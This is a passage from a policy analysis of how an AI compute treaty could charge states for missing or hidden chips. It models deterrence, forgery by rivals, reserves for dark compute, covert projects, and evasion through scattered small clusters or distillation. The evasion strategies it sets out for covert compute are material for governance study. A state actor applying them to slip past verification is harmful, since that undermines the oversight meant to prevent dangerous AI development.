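A charge large enough to deter cheating may also drive an honest state out of the agreement if it can't find some of its chips. Suppose an honest state gets 4 from its declared chips and would get 1 outside the agreement, where suppliers would no longer sell to it, so it will tolerate a charge of up to 3. If the verifier charged it the full 5 for chips that had been lost, the state would do better to leave.

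Capping the charge can solve this problem. With a cap of 2.5, the honest state gets 1.5 and stays in the agreement, while a state that hides compute gets 3.5, which is still less than it would get by declaring it. Any cap between 2 and 3 works in this example.

A state that makes its own chips has less to lose by leaving the agreement. If it would get 2.5 outside, it will tolerate a charge of only 1.5, but deterrence requires a charge above 2, so no cap on the charge can both deter the state and keep it in the agreement. China is roughly in this position, so the charge may work worst on one of the two states that matter most.

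Closer inspection can make up the difference. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage*, describe a model by Winston Harrington in which a regulator inspects firms more or less often depending on their record. A firm may then comply even when compliance costs more in a given period than the expected fine, because a violation today brings more inspections later. This helps when politics keeps fines low, as it would here. If the agreement capped the charge at 1.25 and gave states with an uncleared balance enough extra inspections to raise the chance of discovery to 25 per cent, hiding would be worth 3.75, less than declaring. An honest chip-making state with missing chips would get 2.75, slightly more than it could get outside the agreement.

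Carrying forward the part of a charge above the cap can also weaken deterrence, because a cheating state may expect the agreement to fail before that part falls due. Friedman reports that Plan A's own analysis estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the deal would have a 72 per cent chance of surviving intact for five years and a 63 per cent chance for seven. A charge of 3 due in seven years would then have an expected value of 1.9, which is too little to deter cheating. Debts should therefore fall due within a few years.

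Large states can also threaten to leave the agreement to get their debts forgiven. Forethought warns that an AI race would move fast if Plan A collapsed, so other governments might reasonably prefer to forgive State A's balance, and State A's government would know this. A cap that everyone accepts at the start is safer than a discount that one state extracts in a crisis, because other debtors would see the discount and could demand the same.

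### Rivals who profit from a charge

In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if the inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. Comparing fines with costs was therefore the wrong way to judge the inspections, but an enforcer who keeps the fines has a reason to make that comparison.

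*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) shows that strict monitoring with few offences and lax monitoring with many can produce the same number of detected offences. An outside observer can't tell the two apart, and an enforcer whose revenue depends on detections prefers lax monitoring because it takes less effort. If State A's rivals could use the compute that State A forfeited, they would similarly gain from its missing chips and have little interest in helping to find them. It would be better if nobody received the forfeited compute.

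A rival could also cause another state to be charged. Planting real chips is a poor way to do this to a large country, because a thousand H100s cost about $31 million and the rival gives up as many chips as the target loses from its allowance. Forging an invoice costs almost nothing. An even better option for the rival would be to buy chips through a front company in the target country, take them home and run them while they are charged against the target's allowance.

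The verifier can guard against forgery by requiring good evidence before making an entry, such as matching records from the factory and from a customs service other than the accuser's, along with proof that the buyer exists. A state that submitted false records could also bear the charge it had tried to impose. Suppose a successful forgery is worth 2 to a rival and works half the time, so the rival expects to gain 1. If it also has a 30 per cent chance of being exposed and bearing a charge of 5, its expected loss from exposure is 1.5, so the forgery is no longer worthwhile.

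A stricter standard of evidence also protects states that cheat, because the verifier will have to drop some accurate entries that it can't document. If this reduced the share of hidden chips in the estimate from 60 to 35 per cent, hiding would be worth 4.25 and the state would hide its chips again. If the parties set the standard as high as a criminal court would, they can't expect the charge to deter anyone.

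Exaggerated estimates don't help either, because a charge deters concealment only to the extent that declaring chips removes the charge. If the verifier adds 10,000 imaginary chips to State A's total and leaves them there whatever State A declares, the extra charge gives State A no reason to declare its real chips and brings it closer to leaving the agreement.

### Transit states and poor states

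If the trading hub in the earlier example earned only $300 on each chip that passed through, a levy of $310 per chip would make the trade unprofitable, and it would move elsewhere or stop. On Shavell's reasoning this is the right result, because a trade that can't cover the harm it causes should shrink. But he set aside the question of who bears the loss. The answer here is uncomfortable, because the hub would lose its business while the manufacturer kept its profit on the sale and whoever received the smuggled chips still had them.

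A deposit would spread the burden more fairly. The exporter could pay, say, $3,000 for each chip it ships to a hub and get the money back when an inspector confirms that the chip has reached a declared site. At a loss rate of 1 per cent, an exporter would forfeit about $30 per chip on average, which is small compared with the chip's price. The deposit would also give the exporter a reason to check its customers, which a charge on the hub alone doesn't.

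An exemption for small numbers of chips is the obvious concession to poor states, but smugglers could exploit it. If each of 50 states could lose 500 H100-equivalents without a charge, smugglers could spread 25,000 across those states, more than State A is missing in total.

Insurance is more promising. A common fund could pay 80 per cent of a poor state's charge, so that one smuggling case didn't wreck its computing budget. On its own, this would ruin the incentive not to cheat, since a cheat's expected charge would fall from 3 to 0.6 and hiding would be worth 5.4. The fund should therefore pay only if the state lets searchers go wherever they want. If a full search raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a cheat that made a claim would end up with −0.6, while an honest state would have little to fear from the search.

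If states contributed in proportion to their declared compute, most of the contributions would come from the United States, which also has the most to lose when chips disappear in countries too poor to search for them.

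## How far the rule limits the danger from hidden compute

The charge could serve both to keep the accounts between states fair, so that nobody gains by hiding chips, and to keep the world's total compute below a level the parties consider dangerous. It can achieve the first aim without achieving the second.

Suppose State A and nine other states share a ceiling of 100 units a year, where one unit is 10²⁶ FLOP. Each may use 10 units and does so at declared sites. State A's 20,000 missing H100-equivalents could supply another 2.5 units. The total depends on how State A settles its charge:

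| Settlement | Declared use | Possible hidden use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| State A switches off 2.5 units | 97.5 | 2.5 | 100 |
| State A gives up 2.5 units and the other nine use them | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| State A pays a fine | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 |

The last three settlements all penalize State A, but only the first of them keeps global compute under the ceiling. Even that deduction achieves nothing if State A never meant to use the compute it loses. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses of emission allowances because their industries had shrunk since the base year of 1990. Deducting some of that surplus would not have forced them to cut emissions.

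### A reserve for dark compute

The parties could instead reserve part of the ceiling for dark compute before dividing the rest. If they set aside 6.1 units, the most that State A's missing chips could supply on the high estimate of 48,000, each of the ten states would get 9.39 units instead of 10. The total would then stay within 100 units whether State A was hiding 48,000 chips, 20,000 or none. But if the chips had burned out years ago, the ten states would have given up 6.1 units for nothing.

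No draft agreement contains such a reserve. It works even when nobody knows which state has the chips, but it gives a state little reason to find its own, since everyone shares the cost. The parties would therefore do best to combine it with the charge, and they must avoid cutting declared use twice for the same chips:

*reserve = high estimate of dark compute − charges that states have already met by switching chips off*

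If State A switches off 2.5 units, the reserve needs to be only 3.6 units. This also eases the earlier dispute over median and upper-bound estimates. Each state could bear a charge based on its median, while the reserve covers the risk that the medians are too low.

Even keeping total compute at exactly 100 units wouldn't make the hidden chips safe. Inspectors can see what State A's declared chips are doing, and most of that work may be harmless. Switching off 2.5 units of declared compute leaves any secret project just as large as before, and slightly larger relative to everyone else. A ceiling on total compute is a good safeguard against the world as a whole moving too fast on AI, but a much weaker one against a single group that breaks the rules. To guard against such a group, the parties need to know how far it could get.

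### Plan A's forecast for a covert project

In the branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario that includes a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about a 200th of the open projects' research compute.

The hidden total could exceed half a million H100-equivalents. One team member's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, or a million H100-equivalents. Even at the optimistic end of the group's range, 0.1 per cent would go unmonitored. That is 200,000 H100-equivalents, ten times what State A is missing.

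The planners expect such a project to go slowly because they think compute drives most progress. Their best guess is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go about six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80 per cent range 3.5 to 8; Larsen 2026, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*).

The reasoning is in *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?*, a post on LessWrong. Its model measures an AI's ability by adding up all the compute spent on training it, weighted by how efficient the software was at the time. A tenfold cut in compute at first makes this total grow ten times more slowly. Software keeps improving, though, so growth partly recovers. The slowdown settles at

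*N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))*

where r is how many times weaker the research effort becomes with less compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If r were 3.6 and β were 1, for example, N would be the square root of 36, which is 6. If improvements never got harder to find, N would equal r. If they got harder extremely fast, N would approach the full 10.

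If the same relationship holds for a 200-fold cut, the hidden project would move about 60 times more slowly than the open ones, or between 18 and 120 times using the ends of the range. This is a long extrapolation, and the relationship is only approximate even for a tenfold cut. However, the model also assumes that a project never has to restart its training, which overstates the hidden project's speed.

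Despite the factor of 60, one of the scenario's authors sees a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to act.

### What published research would give away

The factor of 60 applies to a project that has to make its own discoveries. Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, all AI research would be public, so the project could copy everyone else's discoveries. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this transparency rule as roughly that everyone can see whatever any one AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model.

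If the hidden project copies every advance but never gets another chip, it can match what the open projects could do at the start once algorithms have become 200 times more efficient. That takes 2.3 years if efficiency rises tenfold a year, 4.2 years if it rises 3.5-fold, and more than ten years only if it rises less than about 1.7-fold. Matching the open projects of 2029 would not amount to superintelligence, so the danger would come later than these dates. Still, the forecast of more than a decade depends heavily on the agreement slowing algorithmic progress as well as counting chips.

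Plan A tries to slow research progress by steering companies towards bigger training runs and letting the two governments ban particular lines of research. Some advances are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed around particular hardware. One Plan A author estimates that 38 per cent of progress would still leak in a form that covert projects could use. The estimate falls to 24 per cent if only selected auditors see the research and pass on safety findings, and to 7 per cent under the strictest secrecy.

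A critic on LessWrong thinks limits on large clusters miss the main danger. He argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI, which would make those limits useless. He proposes punishing researchers who share such knowledge and having Chinese and American officials monitor each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. This is a good objection with regard to the two governments, but keeping the algorithm secret would at least deny it to smugglers and everyone else.

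Some algorithms help large projects much more than small ones. This seems to favour Plan A, but it gives no protection from hidden clusters of any size, because even small clusters can reach the scale where the gains are large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. State A's 20,000 chips can perform 10²³ FLOP in about three and a half hours, and 16 H100s can do it in about six months.

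A covert project might also skip most of the training by stealing a finished model, or by training a smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Larsen says more research is needed on better ways to bound the gains from distillation. A charge for missing chips doesn't address this, because the model a thief copies was trained on somebody else's declared hardware.

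### MIRI's smaller clusters

Far fewer than 500,000 hidden chips could break the compute limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100-equivalents would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days.

In April 2026 MIRI published work on a gap in that draft. The original definition covered sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents that shared a building, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network. An evader could scatter thousands of chips among small sites, or nodes, and train one model over ordinary internet connections. Although the draft already banned this, an inspector who found a single node would see only a small, apparently legal set of chips, and its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

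Training of this kind has been done on a modest scale. The developers of Covenant-72B trained 20 copies of the model in parallel, synchronised them only once every 30 steps, and compressed the updates 146-fold. MIRI built a simulator to estimate how well such methods would work on larger networks than anyone has tried.

The remedy is a second limit, which requires registration of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. This affects older chips most. The A100, the H100's predecessor, is about a third as fast but can have the same 80 gigabytes, so the most A100s an unregistered node can hold falls from 50 to 16. MIRI calculates that under the new limit, secretly training a model of frontier size would take five times as many nodes and cost nearly twice as much. Technicians would have to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of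 nodes, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep that secret.

That is convincing for a frontier-size model but less reassuring for the draft's limit, which is far lower. Five nodes of 16 H100s each could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, ignoring losses from slow connections. A few technicians could maintain them.

A chip balance would help detect the larger networks, because spreading chips out doesn't change the total. If State A's 20,000 chips sat in 1,250 nodes of 16, the balance would still be 20,000 chips short. But the draft allows small sets to stay unregistered, so the balance would also count the chips in every legal set as missing. The parties would need at least a simple register of these sets, or an allowance for them that evaders could not easily hide their own chips within.

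### Why the two designs disagree

How much danger hidden chips pose depends on the agreement's design. Under Plan A, open projects keep improving, so the danger depends on the hidden project's share of the world's compute. Under MIRI's draft, everyone stops at a fixed level, so the danger depends on how soon hidden chips can pass it. One participant in the discussion of Plan A observed that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under that plan, but might give it a large one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry.

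The time needed at 40 per cent utilisation shows how far apart the standards are. The second column of times is for a run a thousand times larger than the one MIRI's draft bans:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 58 days |

The two proposals also make different assumptions about algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect efficiency to keep rising about threefold a year unless somebody stops it, which is a reason to set the limit very low and to restrict research. Plan A leaves research public and relies on regulators to hold back the dangerous kinds. MIRI's limit looks stricter than it needs to be if regulators can do that, but if they can't, the 1.5 per cent of chips missing under Plan A becomes dangerous well before 2040.

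A charge in proportion to compute fits Plan A much better than it fits an agreement like MIRI's. If 100 of State A's chips were missing, the state would lose about 0.13 per cent of an allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP, but those chips could exceed MIRI's limit within a year. Such an agreement would have to treat any missing batch of that size as a reason to search, however small the charge.

### Adjusting the charge for better algorithms

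State A's missing chips can perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP every year, however good the algorithms are. As algorithms improve, the same entry in the ledger stands for a more capable project. The obvious correction is

*adjusted charge = charge × aᵗ*

where a is the yearly gain in efficiency and t is the number of years since the agreement began.

It is hard to choose a value for *a*. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at approximately 3.5, using models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* concerns the compute needed to match something AI can already do, which is the more relevant measure for a hidden project trailing the leaders. The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI that Epoch AI also reports does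 not belong in this formula, because it describes what users pay.

State A's adjusted charge would be:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 3.5-fold | 8.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 10-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 50-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10³¹ |

After three years, the largest figure is more than 15,000 times the smallest. Uncertainty about the number of missing chips seems minor by comparison, since it produced only a 13-fold range earlier.

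A panel could not settle the matter with existing evidence. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and the published estimates of the rate that Epoch AI collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Much of the gain may come from better training data, which a hidden project might not have. The agreement would also change the rate itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Rates measured during years of racing may therefore be too high once compute is limited.

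When the parties deduct the charge from an allowance, they don't need to adjust the charge for better algorithms, because State A's declared chips benefit from the same algorithms as its missing ones. Multiplying both the charge and the allowance by ten would leave the charge at a quarter of the allowance, while multiplying only the charge would leave State A owing two and a half times its allowance after a year.

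Efficiency matters when the parties decide how many missing chips to tolerate. Suppose they accept a million worldwide at the start. After three years, 125,000 chips would pose the same danger if efficiency doubled every year, about 23,000 if it rose 3.5-fold a year, and 1,000 if it rose tenfold a year. In the middle case, State A's missing chips alone would nearly use up the worldwide limit. The parties would do better to keep the ledger in plain FLOP and, at a yearly review, lower both the tolerated number of missing chips and any ceiling on training runs.

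A yearly review could still come too late for a sudden breakthrough, so any party should be able to call an early one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold and once in a while one of about tenfold. The verifier should not revalue old entries, because, as in the model in *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?*, a new algorithm makes future compute more useful but does not improve computation that is already finished.

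Lowering the limits eventually stops working. If a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP fell tenfold each year, it would reach 10²¹ after three years, which one H100 can perform in about a month. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, an agreement between rivals who distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. No accounting rule can prevent that, since the balance will never be accurate to a single chip.

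### When payment comes too late

The most serious objection to the charge is that no later payment repairs a catastrophe. A polluter can pay for a ruined harvest, but if a covert project loses control of a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to collect the charge. If the project succeeds and its government gains military supremacy, nobody will be able to enforce the charge. Either way, the state would never bear a penalty in proportion to the harm, however large the charge. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead.

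A defender can reply that the charge gives governments a reason to look for missing chips early and isn't meant as compensation. If it works, inspectors find the hardware while the project is still young.

Early discovery seems to matter a great deal. A reader's comment under *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?* described a separate model of military strikes, in which destroying 90 per cent of the leading laboratory's compute and attacking the chip supply chain delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The delay fell to six months if the strike came close to the end of training.

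Whether the charge comes early enough depends on the limit. With registers updated every 90 days, a missing batch might go unnoticed for three months, and the dispute procedure takes about four more. Those seven months are short compared with the decade or more that Plan A expects a covert project to need, but far too long for MIRI's limit, which State A's 20,000 chips could pass in 35 hours. Under such a halt, the search has to begin when the chips go missing, without waiting for the panel.

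The benefit also depends on how many chips the search finds. By the same relationship as before, if a covert project would otherwise need 12 years, losing half its chips would slow it 1.7-fold, to about 20 years. Losing a tenth would add only about one year. These figures again assume that the project does its own research, and published algorithms would shorten both delays.

The reply is persuasive for chips that a government has lost track of or that smugglers have taken. It is much weaker when the government runs the project itself, because it knows where the chips are and may accept a smaller allowance to keep them. The treaty should therefore say that meeting a charge never makes hidden chips lawful, and inspectors should keep looking for them even when the state's balance is zero.
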